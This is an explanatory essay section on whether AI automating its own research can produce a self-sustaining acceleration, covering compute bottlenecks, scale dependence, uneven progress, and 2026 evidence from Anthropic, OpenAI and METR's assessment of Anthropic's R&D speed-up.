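Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends efficiently, an input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI labour had the same share, r would have to exceed 3, near the top of Forethought's range of 1 to 4. Forethought's lower range, 0.5 to 2, already includes a guess at this effect. However, shares of spending can change, and nobody knows what they would be once AI labour became very cheap.

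The result changes if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips could run twice as many experiments at a given level of performance. E would then grow in proportion to L, and the condition would go back to r > 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from models at a fixed level of performance. If they have to test ideas close to the scale of the largest training runs, more efficient algorithms lead to bigger experiments, and the number of experiments stays the same.

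Researchers haven't settled which case is closer to reality. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute by looking at changes in their relative price. Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because the data are poor and it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs. They suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Giving teams random amounts of each would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

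Forethought lists ways around the shortage. One is to extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also remove bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and put more effort into prompting and other methods that need little training. These ideas would help, but Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that did well in small reinforcement-learning runs fell behind in larger ones. The biggest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the switch to Transformers, also depended heavily on scale.

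An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper considers an extreme case of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until developers train larger models, so automated research would stall on a fixed stock of chips. The appendix also offers a more hopeful explanation for scale dependence. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit ever larger training runs because they expected such runs, and with fixed hardware they might look for different methods.

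The most powerful models take months to train, which would also slow the loop but not necessarily stop it. According to Forethought, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, they could train in a third of the time and still raise effective compute tenfold.

### Limits and uneven progress

There must be a limit to what software can do with a given set of chips. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level, since people are only the first species on Earth able to do science. But one part of the software can reach its own limit much sooner. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum rate, ingenuity can at most double its speed.

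AI systems will also be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes, each taking half the compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training as a whole then becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process takes as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up existing code, and least with new model designs.

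The systems themselves might improve just as unevenly. Research on algorithms could make AI rapidly better at that same research without much improving skills that need other kinds of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI-generated training material works best for checkable tasks such as mathematics and code. This narrow acceleration could still matter a great deal for existential risk from cyberattacks, which depend heavily on code, though it would matter less for political strategy.

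*Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, objects that friction builds up as a research effort grows, so adding agents and compute brings more repetition and loss. It expects AI to become central to its own development but still to improve at a pace closer to linear than exponential. Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of scale, as with Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons.

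### How strong was the loop in 2026?

AI developers report that they are rapidly automating their own research. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Also in September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and the agents needed human help on more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours.

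Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this kind of help was enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without growth in staff or compute. They multiplied three quantities, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

- The return to research, which is r. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled every year, so r is 1.
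- The effect of efficiency on ability. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- The effect of ability on research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

With the first two fixed, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made software engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the required 15%.

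Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high. The table uses their formula to show the strength of the loop for other gains over the same 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity | Strength of the loop (above 1, it sustains itself) |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 1.01 |

The first two rows are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. They imply that the loop would have to become about four to seven times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam similarly estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

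Neither result is a good reason to rule out later acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group describe their calibration as very loose and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of an extra point has probably also been growing, since a system that can complete a whole experiment saves far more work than one that can complete a line of code.

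### METR's look inside Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

AI's role in the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

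Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the table above, a 12-fold gain spread over 16 points is just enough for a self-sustaining loop. If the internal model is more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain per point is smaller and may not be enough. The figure also comes from informal polls and interviews about people's own work, while the formula needs the productivity of the whole research effort, including chips.

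If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, AI raised the overall pace by a factor of about 1.7, a small effect for a 12-fold gain in individual productivity. Employees may have overestimated their gains or counted work they would otherwise have skipped, and a shortage of compute may also have slowed the research. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

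Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to measure. He also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's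 Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace is not evidence of compounding, because AI assistance could double the speed of research once and leave it there, and Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout the period. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the pace keeps rising when staff and compute do not.

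A one-time doubling of the rate of progress would still let AI systems reach any attainable threshold sooner. Gaining 40 points on Epoch AI's index takes almost three years at 14 points a year, but a year and a half at 1.9 times that rate.
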